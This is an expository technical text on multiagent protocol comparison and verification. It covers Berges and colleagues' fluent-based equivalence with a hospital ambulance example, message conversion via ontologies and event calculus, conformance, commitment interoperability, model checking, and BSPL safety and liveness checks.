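Let HelpCC stand for CC(h, n, accept(h, n, HelpGive), HelpGive), the hospital's commitment to help the nurse if it accepts her request. HelicopterCC is the corresponding commitment to tell her whether a helicopter can come. When the public hospital helps, the fluents develop like this:

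| State | Message just sent | Fluents that hold |
|---|---|---|
| B | IdentifiedHelpReq | HelpCC, IDInfo |
| D | HelpAcceptance | IDInfo, HelpResponse |
| E | HelicopterReq | IDInfo, HelpResponse, HelicopterCC |
| F | AccidentInform | IDInfo, HelpResponse, HelicopterCC, AccidentInfo |
| G | HelicopterInform | IDInfo, HelpResponse, AccidentInfo, HelicopterInfo |

HelpAcceptance ends HelpCC because it is a responsive, and the hospital's last message ends HelicopterCC in the same way. The five branches leave these fluents:

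| Branch | Final fluents |
|---|---|
| P1, refusal | HelpCC, IDInfo, Rejection |
| P1, help | IDInfo, HelpResponse, AccidentInfo, HelicopterInfo |
| P2, early refusal | HelpCC, IDInfo, Rejection |
| P2, late refusal | IDInfo, InsuranceInfo, LateRejection |
| P2, help | IDInfo, InsuranceInfo, HelpResponse, AccidentInfo, HelicopterInfo |

Berges and colleagues also list HelicopterCC for the last branch in one place, but under their axioms the hospital's answer terminates it, and their comparison leaves it out.

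If the hospital refuses to help a nurse, its conditional commitment to her remains, because rejections don't terminate commitments. Oddly, if it agrees, she ends up with no commitment to help, and she never had an unconditional one. Despite its name, HelpAcceptance is a responsive and an inquiry but not a subclass of Accept, so it doesn't create the unconditional commitment C(h, n, HelpGive). The hospital can therefore agree, hear about the accident and send nobody without breaking a commitment. Making HelpAcceptance a subclass of Accept as well would create the commitment, but the designer would also have to stop the reply itself from counting as the promised help.

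Both refusals in P2 are HelpRefusal messages with the same effects, yet HelpCC survives the early one and is missing after the late one, so a message before the late refusal must have ended it. This was probably the hospital's question about insurance, which ends HelpCC if it counts as a responsive to the nurse's request. The question can't be an ordinary acceptance, because the acceptance fluent would then still hold at the end.

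Berges and colleagues also number the late rejection as a different fluent from the early one, so it has a separate name in the table. The Reject axiom would produce the same fluent both times if the hospital were rejecting the same request. Perhaps the late one rejects the patient's eligibility instead. The scores show that none of this affects the result.

### The scores and the verdict

Of the six possible pairs of branches, four are infeasible, because each branch in the pair leaves some fluent that has no counterpart in the other:

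| | P1, refusal | P1, help |
|---|---|---|
| P2, early refusal | (3, 0, 0, 0), f = 1 | Infeasible |
| P2, late refusal | Infeasible | Infeasible |
| P2, help | Infeasible | (4, 0, 0, 1), f = 0.8 |

The two refusals without an insurance check match exactly. The two helping branches share four fluents but not InsuranceInfo, so their score is 4/5. Only one matching is possible, and its total score is 1.8.

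If the late refusal instead left HelpCC and the same Rejection as the early one, it would form a feasible pair with the public refusal and score 3/4, but the early refusal would still be the better match, with a score of 1.

The program outputs `P1[ECR]P2`, which is easiest to read from the right. Deleting the late refusal from P2 gives a restriction (R). Removing the exchange about insurance from the helping branch then gives a complement to infix (C). The resulting protocol is equivalent (E) to P1.

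Berges and colleagues justify the middle step by noting that the leftover fluent, InsuranceInfo, arises at an inner state of its branch. Their definition asks for more than that. Some state has to divide the public branch into an opening that matches an opening of the private branch and a closing that matches a closing of it. State B does this:

| Part | In P1 | In P2 | Fluents |
|---|---|---|---|
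| Opening | A to B | A to C | HelpCC, IDInfo |
| Cut out | Nothing | C to F | InsuranceInfo |
| Closing | B to G | F to J | HelpResponse, AccidentInfo, HelicopterInfo |

So the verdict is right as long as a suffix starts with no fluents. Otherwise every closing of the private branch would end with InsuranceInfo, and the relation would fail.

The shortcut through inner states can also give the wrong answer. If the nurse in the public hospital identifies herself only at the end, the final fluents and the scores stay the same, and InsuranceInfo still comes from the middle of the private branch. But after the first message, every opening of the public branch lacks IDInfo, while the private branch has it from state C on. The only openings that match are the bare requests for help, and what follows them leaves InsuranceInfo in P2 but not in P1. No division works, so the relation does not hold.

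### What one scenario can establish

Berges and colleagues published the mechanism in *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* in November 2011. They implemented it in Java, with Pellet as the description logic reasoner. The ambulance example is their only full scenario, and they describe it as an illustration of feasibility. They report no running times, no collection of test protocols and no comparison with the judgement of people who know the protocols.

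The scenario is also easy. Berges and colleagues treat corresponding fluents from the two hospitals as the same individual under different names, so the scenario assumes that both systems describe a nurse's identity or an accident in the same terms. In practice, aligning two suppliers' vocabularies is much of the difficulty. Every match in the table is an equivalence, so the example doesn't test specialisation, the main reason for having an ontology of fluents. It also doesn't include a pair of unrelated protocols that the program should reject.

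In 2008 Berges and colleagues proposed that an agent could use the result of such a comparison to replace its own protocol with the other agent's while running. An ambulance agent built for P1 would have to adopt P2, because the private hospital will not help without the insurance details. The agent would also have to get those details from another source, because no reasoner can supply them.

Switching protocols in the middle of a conversation is harder still. State B of P1 has the same fluents as state C of P2, so an agent can switch just before the hospital replies. Once the public hospital has agreed, P2 has no matching state, because the private hospital never agrees before InsuranceInfo holds. In 2007, Seung Hwan Ryu and colleagues studied how to move running conversations from an old protocol to a new one, although they compared only the protocols' structure.

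### Paying first

Comparing completed branches misses risks that exist only partway through. If a designer of NetBill omits Yolum and Singh's precondition on payment, the customer can pay without a quote and before the goods arrive. Under their axioms, this sale ends with `goods`, `paid` and `receipt`, as does the three-message sale that starts with the goods. The valuation is (3, 0, 0, 0), the score is 1, and the two sales are equivalent by the journal definition. However, only the customer who pays first has no claim on the merchant.

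The equality depends on Yolum and Singh's Axiom 10, which ends a conditional commitment when the debtor delivers early. Neither of Berges and colleagues' two rules for commitments does this. Under their rules, the pay-first sale ends with one more fluent, the merchant's promise of a receipt in return for payment, and the score drops to 3/4. The program would then report a difference between the sales, but for a bad reason, since the customer who took the greater risk appears to have gained an extra promise.

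The ordered traces of 2008 do better at first. Here are three sales, with exact times left out:

| Messages | Ordered trace | Is the customer exposed? |
|---|---|---|
| Goods, payment, receipt | goods, paid, receipt | No |
| Payment, goods, receipt | paid, goods, receipt | Yes |
| Quote, acceptance, payment, goods, receipt | paid, goods, receipt | No |

Berges and colleagues' earlier definition distinguishes the sales in the top two rows because their traces differ at the first position. It doesn't distinguish the bottom two, because the commitments that protect the customer after a quote and an acceptance have ended by the final state and so don't appear in the trace. The order of the facts that remain in the final state is therefore a poor guide to risk.

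A designer who cares about this risk can test for it directly, by requiring that the following hold at every state:

```
paid → receipt ∨ C(mer, cus, receipt)
```

In words, whenever the customer has paid, either the receipt has arrived or the merchant owes it. The sales that start with the goods or with a quote pass. The sale that starts with a payment fails from its first message until the receipt arrives.

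Another remedy is to change the program's input rather than the program. A merchant can disappear at any point, so the designer can let a branch end after any message. The pay-first sale then has a branch that ends with only `paid`. The goods-first sale has no such branch, so the two are no longer equivalent. This change also makes other comparisons stricter. AskTime would gain a branch in which B accepts but never answers, and the version that combines the acceptance and the answer would become a restriction of AskTime instead of its equivalent, which seems a fair description of how they differ.

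### Who makes the choice

Final fluents also leave out which agent decided how the conversation would end. In the protocol X below, a client asks a weather station for a reading and the station chooses which one to send. In Y, the client chooses:

```
X:  (x0, ReadingRequest, x1)
    (x1, TempInform, x2)        (x1, HumidityInform, x3)

Y:  (y0, TempRequest, y1)       (y1, TempInform, y2)
    (y0, HumidityRequest, y3)   (y3, HumidityInform, y4)
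```

Each protocol has one branch that leaves TempInfo and another that leaves HumidityInfo. The answers are responsives, so they end the conditional commitments that the requests created. X and Y are therefore equivalent under the journal definition. But a client that needs the temperature can always ask for it in Y, while in X it may get the humidity every time.

Bisimulation, the step-by-step relation that Desai's group used, can distinguish X from Y. The different request labels alone would be enough for that, so a fairer test gives all three requests the label Request. Both protocols then allow the same two conversations, Request followed by TempInform and Request followed by HumidityInform.

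They still aren't bisimilar. A Request takes X from x0 to x1, and Y has to match this step by moving to y1 or y3. At x1 the station can send either reading, but at y1 it can send only the temperature and at y3 only the humidity. So whichever state Y moved to, X can take a step that Y cannot match. Bisimulation detects that the choice of reading comes after the request in X and with the request in Y.

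With the common label, however, a Request from y0 can lead to two different states, so Y is no longer deterministic, and Berges and colleagues exclude nondeterministic systems. For deterministic systems, bisimulation is no finer than a comparison of message sequences and the points where they may stop. Bisimulation also doesn't distinguish who makes a choice, only when it occurs. If labels omit the sender, a protocol in which the buyer picks the delivery day is bisimilar to one in which the seller does. A comparison meant to protect one of the agents needs to record who sends each message.

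The ambulance verdict has the same limitation. P1 relates to a restriction of P2 that deletes the late refusal. Only the private hospital can give up that option, so the nurse has to allow for a late refusal whatever her own agent does.

### Many branches and endless ones

Listing branches is manageable when the hospitals' protocols have only two or three, but the number of pairs to compare grows even faster than the number of branches. If two protocols each have n successive two-way choices, each has 2^n branches, and there are 4^n pairs to check, about a trillion when n is 20.

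A program can avoid some of this work when different choices lead to the same state with the same fluents. It can carry that set of fluents forward with a count of the branches that produced it, instead of listing each branch separately. This does not help when each choice leaves its own fluent, because there are then 2^n different final sets.

A designer can model haggling in a system without cycles by capping the number of counter-offers, but the cap affects the result of the comparison. Suppose each counter-offer replaces the fluents of the one before, and consider only conversations that end in a deal. A protocol with at most three counter-offers has four branches, and one with at most five has six. Every branch leaves the same class of fluents. By the journal definition, the first protocol is a restriction of the second, although both lead to the same kinds of deal.

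### Equivalence is not conformance

Knowing how two protocols are related does not settle whether a given agent follows either of them. That is the question of conformance, which Berges and colleagues regard as closely related but leave out of their work. In 2003 Ulrich Endriss and colleagues defined three levels of it, for protocols that are deterministic finite state machines written as simple logic programs. Each level includes the one above it:

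| Level | What the agent must do | Example from P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Never send a message that the protocol forbids at that point | The nurse's agent may ignore the question about insurance |
| Exhaustive | Send some permitted message whenever the protocol calls for one | The nurse's agent must answer the question |
| Robust | Respond to a forbidden message by pointing out the violation | If the hospital answers about a helicopter before anybody has asked, the nurse's agent must object |

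An agent that never sends a message is weakly conformant, so weak conformance protects other agents from wrong messages but does not ensure that anyone reaches a hospital.

An ambulance agent built for P1 fails even the weak test in P2, because P2 does not allow its first message, IdentifiedHelpReq. If a translator split that message in two, the agent would still fail the exhaustive test when the hospital asked about insurance. `P1[ECR]P2` holds despite these failures because it relates the protocols' effects, not the agents' abilities.

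Matteo Baldoni and colleagues wanted conformance to guarantee that agents can work together, even if nobody has tested them as a group. Their 2006 test uses nondeterministic automata and is based on simulation, in which a program follows the agent's policy and the protocol side by side and compares the options at each step. An agent may leave out some of the messages that the protocol lets it send, as long as it keeps at least one wherever it has to speak, but it must be able to receive every message that the protocol lets others send.

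Whether an agent still conforms to P2 without the late refusal depends on which agent drops it. A private hospital that never refuses after checking the insurance still conforms, since it has only given up one of its own options. A nurse's agent that can't process a late refusal does not conform, and will be stuck when one arrives. The method gives the relation `[R]` in both cases, because it counts a missing branch as a restriction regardless of which agent controls it.

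Conformance doesn't imply equivalence either. A private hospital that immediately refuses every request sends only permitted messages and replies whenever it should, but it implements only one of P2's three branches. In 2006, Amit Chopra and Munindar Singh called the property it lacks coverage, and proved that conformance, coverage and interoperability are independent under their definitions. This doesn't contradict Baldoni and colleagues, who defined conformance to include interoperability.

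According to Berges and colleagues, both Endriss's and Baldoni's groups treat communicative acts as atomic, with no content or meaning. An agent that sends a supplier's subclass of `inform` would therefore fail where the protocol specifies `inform`. An ontology could relax this by letting an agent send narrower classes of message than the protocol specifies and accept broader ones. For example, a weather station may answer a request for the temperature in Celsius, since that is still a temperature. But it must not accept only requests for Celsius, because a client that follows the protocol might ask for Fahrenheit. A station that narrows both the requests it accepts and the answers it sends can be a specialization of the general protocol by the journal definition and still leave that client without a reading.

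## Checking that a translated message keeps its effects

Comparing two protocols by their final fluents is useful only if each agent can read the other's messages. Existing systems differ widely in how they build messages and what they mean by them, so an agent may not give its messages the meanings a protocol assumes. Berges and colleagues address this problem in their 2013 paper on message conversion, the source of the query to Aingeru about Helen's vital signs. The paper describes how to convert a single message and defines a test for whether the converted message keeps the effects of the original.

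### From one system's format to another's

A manager agent in each system runs the conversion with the help of a translation module:

1. The sender's manager passes the message to the translation module, which splits it into the content and an envelope that holds the message type, sender and receiver.
2. One translator turns the envelope into assertions in the ontology's terms, another does the same for the content, and the manager gets back the two results joined into one message.
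3. A reasoner adds everything that follows from these assertions and the sender's ontologies.
4. The manager sends the enlarged set to the receiver's manager.
5. A second reasoner adds what follows from the receiver's ontologies.
6. Translators turn the result into the receiver's format.

The envelope and content need separate translators because a message can combine any communication language with any content language. Aingeru's agents read OWL directly, so Helen's query skips the last step. Aingeru recognises the query as one of its own message types in step 5.

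The manager sends M ∪ M_der, where M is the original set of assertions and M_der is the set that the sender's reasoner derives from it. Sending M alone might not be enough. Suppose a hospital has its own message type, UrgentVitalsQuery, which its part of the ontology defines as a subclass of Inquiry. Aingeru has no such class, but M_der includes the assertion that the message is an inquiry, which Aingeru can use.

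Berges and colleagues prefer using a reasoner to translating message types directly. If a supplier has twenty types of inquiry, direct translation needs twenty routines, whereas a reasoner needs only twenty subsumption axioms. A type that belongs under two shared classes needs no special treatment. Administrators still have to write the axioms, and somebody has to write the translators between formats, which the paper mostly does not discuss.

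### Effects from one moment to the next

The test uses the discrete event calculus, in which time advances in whole steps. It relies on three of the axioms in Erik Mueller's version:

```
DEC5    HoldsAt(f, t+1)  ← HoldsAt(f, t) ∧ ¬ReleasedAt(f, t+1)
                           ∧ ¬∃e [Happens(e, t) ∧ Terminates(e, f, t)]

DEC9    HoldsAt(f, t+1)  ← Happens(e, t) ∧ Initiates(e, f, t)

DEC10   ¬HoldsAt(f, t+1) ← Happens(e, t) ∧ Terminates(e, f, t)
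```

A fluent that holds now still holds at the next step unless an event terminates it or it is released (DEC5). A released fluent is one that an event has freed to change by itself, like the position of a spinning coin. A fluent holds one step after an event initiates it (DEC9) and is false one step after an event terminates it (DEC10).

DEC10 supplies the negative conclusion that Shanahan's simple version lacked, but it can also make some axioms for messages contradictory. In the simple version, when a weather station accepts and reports in one message, Yolum and Singh's rule wrongly lets its commitment to report survive. With DEC9 and DEC10, the message both initiates and terminates the commitment, so the commitment would both hold and not hold afterwards. The extra condition that fixed the simple version also removes this contradiction.

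To apply DEC5, a program must establish that no event terminated the fluent, and for this it needs circumscription. Lee and Palla (2014), in *Reformulating the Situation Calculus and the Event Calculus in the General Theory*, give the definition:

```
CIRC[F; p]  =  F ∧ ¬∃u [(u < p) ∧ F(u)]
```

That is, F is true, and would not be true if p applied to fewer things. Like Shanahan, Berges and colleagues circumscribe the effect axioms and the record of events separately. Neither circumscription covers ReleasedAt, so the starting facts must also state that no fluent is released. *Event Calculus Meets Hybrid ASP* (2026), which encodes the same numbered axioms as a program, also leaves ReleasedAt open.

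The published set-up needs another correction. Berges and colleagues turn each subsumption between message classes into a rule about events, so that an agent that sends a FIPA-Query-Ref also sends an Inquiry. But they add the rule only after circumscribing a record that contains just the FIPA-Query-Ref, which makes that the only event. The rule then contradicts the circumscribed record if the two sendings count as different events under the axioms, as they normally would in event calculus theories. Lee and Palla allow rules of this form inside the circumscribed record. Moving the rule there solves the problem, because the smallest record that satisfies it contains both events.

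### When a conversion is satisfactory

Suppose an agent sends message m at time t, and let the context Γ be the set of facts that hold at t. From Γ, the sender's system derives Φ1, the set of facts that hold at t+1. The receiver's system, which has its own class for the message, derives its own set, Φ2, from the same Γ. The conversion is satisfactory if Φ2 is consistent and entails Φ1. Without the consistency requirement, a receiving system with contradictory axioms would always pass, because a contradiction entails everything.

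Berges and colleagues don't require entailment in the other direction. They want the receiver to understand at least what the sender meant, but allow the receiving system to add effects of its own. They argue that requiring the two sets of effects to be equivalent would be too strict for open environments, where each system chooses its own language.

This is reasonable if Aingeru's extra effect is an entry in a patient's file, but less reasonable if it binds the sender. Suppose a client asks a weather station for the temperature, and the station's system treats every such query as a commitment to pay a fee. Φ2 then contains everything in Φ1 plus the client's commitment to pay, so the conversion counts as satisfactory even though the client never agreed to the fee.

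Berges and colleagues also test a conversion only in the context in which the agents use it. In their example, messages m1 and m2 differ only in their class, and m2 is the proposed conversion of m1. The effect axioms are these:

```
Initiates(send(A1(m)), k, t)
Initiates(send(A1(m)), g, t)  ← HoldsAt(f, t)
Initiates(send(A2(m)), k, t)
```

Both messages initiate k, but m1 also initiates g if f already holds. The verdict therefore depends on f:

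| Context | After m1 | After m2 | Satisfactory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| f holds | f, g, k | f, k | No, g is missing |
| Nothing holds | k | k | Yes |

A shop's order message m1 might establish the fact k that an order exists and, if the customer has a loyalty card (f), also the shop's commitment g to give a discount. Another shop's order message that establishes only k is an adequate conversion of m1 for customers without a card. Rejecting it for all customers because it omits the discount commitment for cardholders would be wasteful, and Berges and colleagues make the same argument in general terms.

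However, somebody has to know the context and repeat the test whenever it changes. The definition also assumes that both systems start from the same Γ, but two systems that need a translator to exchange one message may well have different records of what came before.

### The proof for Helen's query

Berges and colleagues prove that the conversion of Helen's query is satisfactory, starting from an empty context. In their notation, a01 is the sender, a02 is Aingeru's agent, f01 is the report the sender asks for, and RE01 is the expression describing what the report should contain.

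The proof uses one effect axiom, which Berges and colleagues give for inquiries. Sending an inquiry creates a conditional commitment, under which the receiver owes the sender an answer once it accepts. Their earlier axioms gave this effect only to requests, so this axiom extends it to messages classified only as inquiries. The axiom also fits the Query protocol, in which FIPA (2000) describes a query as a request to inform.

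On the sender's side, a FIPA-Query-Ref is an Inquiry, so by the effect axiom and DEC9 a conditional commitment holds one step later: a02 will owe the report if it accepts. On Aingeru's side, an A-VitalSignQueryRef is also an Inquiry, and the same commitment follows. Each side also has three facts about the content. To finish the proof, every fact on the sender's side has to follow from Aingeru's:

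| Sender's fact | How it follows from Aingeru's facts |
|---|---|
| The conditional commitment | Aingeru has the same one |
| f01 has RE01 as its query | Aingeru has the same fact |
| RE01 is a referring expression | RE01 is a VitalSignInfRef, and all of those are referring expressions |
| f01 is a FIPA-Inform-Ref | f01 is a VitalSignInfGive and therefore a report act, and a report act with a referring expression as its query is a FIPA-Inform-Ref |

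The commitments match because both systems use the same effect axiom for the same shared class. Once each reasoner has classified the message as an inquiry, the message's effects need no further proof. So the proof mainly tests the class alignment, the axioms that connect each system's own classes to the shared ones.

Many conversions would keep a message's effects. OWL reasoning only adds conclusions, so a message sent as an inquiry is still an inquiry when it is received. If only shared classes have effect axioms, and both systems use the same axioms, the receiver's version keeps all the original effects and can fail the test only by adding a contradictory one. The test is harder to pass when a system attaches effects to its own classes, as the first shop does with its discount. The test also can't detect differences that are lost when KQML's `tell` and FIPA's `inform` are treated as equivalent,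 because both inherit the same effects from Assertive.

The details of the proof also need some repair. Berges and colleagues derive the facts about the content by inertia, but an empty context gives DEC5 nothing to carry forward. The context has to include the descriptions of f01 and RE01 from the start, and since each system describes them in its own classes, the two contexts are no longer the same. The last row of the table depends on a rule that the paper lists among the sender's constraints, so Aingeru's facts alone do not entail the conclusion. This is a minor problem for FIPA's classes, because they belong to the layer that both systems share. If the sender had used a class of its own, the test would have required both systems' ontologies.

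More seriously, none of the sender's four facts mentions vital signs. If Aingeru had misread the query as a question about Helen's location, with the same f01 and RE01, the same proof would have succeeded. The definition already covers this, since Berges and colleagues include classes from the subject area, such as VitalSign, among the facts to compare. If the sender's facts also stated that RE01 has a vital sign as its subject, the proof would fail for the misreading.

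### Comparing what the debtor and the creditor infer

Berges and colleagues regard *Constitutive Interoperability* (Chopra and Singh, 2008) as the work closest to their own. A constitutive rule specifies what an action counts as, for example that raising a hand counts as a bid. A regulative rule restricts when somebody may perform the action, for example that nobody may bid after the auction closes. Chopra and Singh compare agents only by constitutive rules. Each agent has its own list of these rules, such as "Offer means that the merchant will owe the goods if the customer pays", and two agents' lists may differ.

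Two agents are interoperable if, whenever the creditor infers a commitment, the debtor infers it too. This has to hold after every possible exchange of messages, but only when no message is still in transit. The debtor may infer commitments that the creditor doesn't expect, because Chopra and Singh consider these harmless.

Both definitions are one-directional, but they choose the direction differently. Berges and colleagues ask whether the receiver infers what the sender infers. Chopra and Singh ask whether the debtor infers what the creditor infers. For Helen's query these amount to the same thing, since the receiver is the debtor. In other cases they come apart:

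| Message | Sender infers | Receiver infers | Satisfactory conversion? | Interoperable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen's query | Receiver owes a report if it accepts | The same | Yes | Yes |
| Merchant's quote | No commitment | Merchant owes goods if paid | Yes | No |
| Merchant's quote | Merchant owes goods and a receipt if paid | Merchant owes goods if paid | No | Yes |
| Query with a fee | No debt | Sender owes a fee | Yes | No |

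Chopra and Singh's direction is better for commitments. In the second row, the customer may pay for goods that the merchant never promised, and an interoperability test should detect that. The third row supports their direction less clearly, since a customer who doesn't know about the promised receipt may never ask for it. A converter could use Chopra and Singh's direction for commitments and the other direction for ordinary facts.

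Chopra and Singh also give a procedure that checks the lists of rules before the agents exchange anything. For each commitment that an agent expects to be owed, it checks three things:

- The debtor's list has a rule for the same message that promises at least as much, on conditions that are no harder to meet.
- Whatever the creditor does to meet the condition also meets it in the debtor's view.
- Any message that discharges the commitment in the debtor's view also discharges it in the creditor's.

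Suppose a customer and a merchant agree on what an offer means, but the merchant accepts only credit cards. The customer pays cash and concludes that the merchant owes the goods, while the merchant concludes nothing. The procedure detects this problem in advance. Under the test of satisfactory conversion, the offer would pass, and only the payment message would fail, when the customer sends it.

Agents can pass the procedure while disagreeing about what has happened. In one of Chopra and Singh's examples, the customer expects either goods or a refund, and takes the merchant's shipping message to mean that a refund has arrived, while the merchant takes it to mean that the goods have. Both consider the commitment discharged, so they are interoperable. The shipping message would fail Berges and colleagues' test, because the customer's system doesn't infer that the goods have arrived.

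The procedure covers only pairs of agents and leaves out cancelling, releasing, delegating and assigning commitments. It also assumes that the agents' vocabularies already match, which is what the ontology is meant to achieve. The two methods could therefore be combined, with a reasoner aligning the terms and Chopra and Singh's procedure comparing the commitments.

Two agents can interpret every message identically and still disagree about their commitments. *Generalized Commitment Alignment* (Chopra and Singh, 2015) describes a case in which Alice offers to sell Bob a book for $12, then cancels the offer while his payment is on its way. Bob paid before he heard of the cancellation, so he infers that she owes him the book. Alice cancelled before she heard of the payment, so she infers that she owes nothing. Testing each message separately can't reveal this disagreement, because it comes from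 the order in which the messages arrive.

In *Multiagent Commitment Alignment* (Chopra and Singh, 2009), the protocol gives priority to one of the two agents, and that priority determines whether the commitment survives. In the 2015 version, a cancellation ends every commitment in its transaction, whatever order the messages arrive in. Alice and Bob are then aligned because they agree that she owes him nothing, but he has paid $12 and still needs a separate rule that entitles him to a refund.

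## Protocol verification from 2010 to language-model agents

Comparing final fluents would not have revealed that Alice's and Bob's messages could cross. Several methods developed since 2010 address other questions about protocols: whether agents kept their commitments in a particular run, whether every run has some property, whether one protocol is a kind of another, and whether agents can carry out a protocol when messages arrive late or out of order.

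### Did this run keep its commitments?

In 2010 Fornara and Colombetti expressed commitments in OWL 2, the current version of OWL, so that a reasoner could help monitor them. SWRL rules did part of the work and a Java program did the rest. The plum sale shows why a reasoner needs such a program. Suppose the seller has promised delivery by Friday, and a designer defines violations like this:

```
Violated ≡ Commitment ⊓ DeadlinePassed ⊓ ¬Fulfilled
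```

By Saturday nobody has recorded a delivery. An OWL reasoner can't conclude from this that the seller has broken its promise, as a person would, because the plums may have arrived unrecorded. Once the deadline passes, an outside program has to assert that the commitment is unfulfilled, and the reasoner can then classify it as violated. If a delivery note dated Friday turns up on Monday, the program has to withdraw its assertion, or the ontology will become inconsistent. An event calculus monitor in Prolog can detect the violation without this added assertion.

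Monitoring uses actual dates, so it can distinguish a Friday delivery from a Saturday one, which a comparison of final fluents usually can't. But it covers only one run, and it reports a breach after the harm has occurred. It also doesn't help the NetBill customer who pays first, because the merchant has no commitment that keeping the money would violate.

### Does every run have the property?

A model checker is a program that explores every state a system can reach and either confirms a property or returns a run that violates it. Jamal Bentahar, Mohamed El-Menshawy and colleagues adapted this technique to commitments. They started from computation tree logic (CTL), a temporal logic in which AG p means that p holds in every reachable state and EF p means that some continuation leads to a state where p holds. To this they added operators for commitments and for their fulfilment and violation.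 NetBill was one of their test cases. In the notation of the NetBill axioms, a designer might want to check these two properties:

```
AG (paid → receipt ∨ C(mer, cus, receipt))
AG (C(mer, cus, receipt) → EF receipt)
```

The first is the earlier test for exposed customers. If the protocol lets the customer start by paying, the checker returns a one-message counterexample. The second requires that a merchant who owes a receipt always remains able to provide one.

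Bentahar and colleagues define a commitment through the variables that debtor and creditor share, which represent their communication channel, rather than treating it as a fluent. These variables determine which states are accessible from the current one, and the debtor is committed to p if p holds in every accessible state. The definition resembles the one for a program's knowledge in distributed systems. It implies that every agent is committed to every logical truth, which is harmless for verification but strange as an account of promising.

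Checking such formulas is PSPACE-complete if the input describes the agents as concurrent programs. Plain CTL has the same complexity, so adding commitments does not move the problem into a harder complexity class. The problem can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, but every known method can take exponential time.

A model checker often does better than a program that lists branches. If both options always lead to the same next state, a protocol with 20 successive two-way choices has only 21 states, and the checker visits each one once. It can also handle cycles if the number of states is finite. However, someone must first specify the property to be checked, while effect-based equivalence can reveal differences between two protocols that no designer had thought to look for.

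### Is one protocol a kind of another?

In 2013, Scott Gerard and Munindar Singh published a method for checking whether one protocol refines another, in the way that paying by cheque is a kind of paying, although it involves a bank and different messages. Their tool, Proton, performs the check with a model checker, using a mapping between the protocols that the designer supplies.

The designer's mapping determines whether a customer who writes a bad cheque has paid. The customer has paid if the designer maps "paid" in the general protocol to handing over the cheque, but not if the designer maps it to the bank's transfer. Berges and colleagues' reasoner infers correspondences from class definitions rather than requiring a mapping, but somebody still has to decide whether a handed-over cheque belongs in the class of payments.

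Gerard and Singh tested Proton on several protocols from the literature, and it confirmed the refinements they expected and no others. These tests are better evidence than the ambulance scenario because they include pairs that the tool should reject. In 2019 Samuel Christie, Amit Chopra and Munindar Singh studied refinement for information protocols, which don't specify a message order.

### Protocols without a message order

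Singh (2011), in *Information-Driven Interaction-Oriented Programming*, introduced the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language (BSPL), in which a designer states only what information each message needs and what it produces. AskTime looks like this:

```
AskTime {
  roles A, B
  parameters out ID key, out question, out time

  A → B: TimeRequest[out ID, out question]
  B → A: TimeAccept[in ID, in question, out agreed]
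  B → A: TimeInform[in ID, in question, in agreed, out time]
}
```

The sender must already know the value of a parameter marked `in` from another message. A parameter marked `out` gets its value in this message, and the sender must not know a value for it beforehand. B therefore can't accept before it has received the request, and can't give the time before it has accepted, because TimeInform needs the value of `agreed`. If the designer deletes `in agreed` from the last line, B may answer before accepting, after accepting, or without accepting at all. The same protocol then covers both a station that accepts first and one that answers at once.

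A run is complete when every parameter in the protocol's heading has a value. Here `agreed` is private (it doesn't appear in the heading), so a version without an acceptance has the same public parameters. Moving `agreed` into the heading would make the acceptance part of the result. Designers who use effect axioms face the same choice when they decide whether an acceptance leaves a fluent behind, but the choice is easier to overlook there.

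The key, ID, distinguishes one run from another. BSPL handles repetition without cycles by allowing a key to have several parts. In Singh's insurance example, each claim has its own identifier as well as the policy's, so one policy can lead to any number of claims. Keys also keep agents from mistaking an old acceptance for a reply to a new request.

BSPL makes two messages exclude each other by having both produce the same parameter. This is how a buyer accepts or rejects a quote in Singh's Order protocol:

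```
B → S: accept[in ID, in item, in price, out rID]
B → S: reject[in ID, in item, in price, out rID]
```

A parameter can have only one value per run, so the buyer may send only one of these messages. The two definitions are identical except for the messages' names. Accepted and rejected orders both end with values for the same four parameters, so a program that compared protocols by which parameters have values would treat accepting and rejecting as the same.

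Singh meant designers to add the difference in a separate layer. A message definition can have a `means` clause that states a commitment. For example, creating an insurance policy can express the insurer's conditional commitment to process a claim if the customer files one. He also objected to ending a protocol whenever no unconditional commitments are open, since that condition also holds before anybody has sent a message.

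### Races and dead ends

*Semantics and Verification of Information-Based Protocols* (Singh, 2012) defines three protocol properties that a program can check before anyone builds an agent. A protocol is enactable if at least one run gives every public parameter a value. It is safe if no run gives a parameter two values for the same key. It is live if the agents can still complete it from any point a run can reach.

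His examples include a purchase protocol, in which a shipper delivers the goods, and several faulty protocols:

| Protocol | Fault | Enactable | Safe | Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Abrupt Cancel | The buyer can cancel while the seller is sending the goods | Yes | No | Yes |
| Purchase Unsafe | The buyer can both accept and reject | Yes | No | Yes |
| Purchase No Ship | Nobody gives the shipper the address | Yes | Yes | No |
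| Local Conflict | Each of two necessary messages rules out the other | No | Yes | No |

Abrupt Cancel has the same kind of race as the one between Alice and Bob. Two different agents can each send a message that determines the outcome, and neither can know what the other has just done. According to Singh, when different agents can send conflicting messages, the protocol is safe only if an earlier choice by a single agent determines which message can occur. In Purchase, the buyer makes that choice by accepting or rejecting. A buyer who rejects never produces the address that the shipper needs for a delivery.

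Purchase No Ship is enactable because a rejection completes it. If the buyer accepts, however, the run can never end. Comparing its final fluents with those of Purchase would show only that a branch is missing, so a designer could mistake the protocol for an ordinary restriction of Purchase.

The checking program translates a protocol into logical clauses and passes them to a SAT solver, which searches for a way to make all of them true. For Purchase, 70 clauses describe what can happen, for instance that the buyer receives a quote only after the seller sends one. To test safety, the program adds clauses that require two conflicting messages to both occur. If the solver finds no solution, the protocol is safe. Checking all three properties takes 99 clauses in total for Purchase and 207 for FIPA's Request protocol, which are small inputs for a modern solver.

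*Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2025) describes a faster checker called Tango. In its three-message example, a buyer requests an item and may pay at any time afterwards, and the seller may ship as soon as it has received either message. The protocol has 12 complete sequences of events, where an event is the sending or receipt of a message. Tango reduces these to one representative sequence and checks liveness and safety in about a thousandth of a second each. Listing every sequence takes nearly six times as long. The time saved is trivial here, but the number of sequences grows quickly with the number of messages.

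In a faulty version, the shipment message sets `paid` where it should set `status`. Tango finds that the protocol is not safe, because buyer and seller can both set `paid`, and not live, because no message can set `status`, so the run gets stuck. It returns a sequence of events for each fault.

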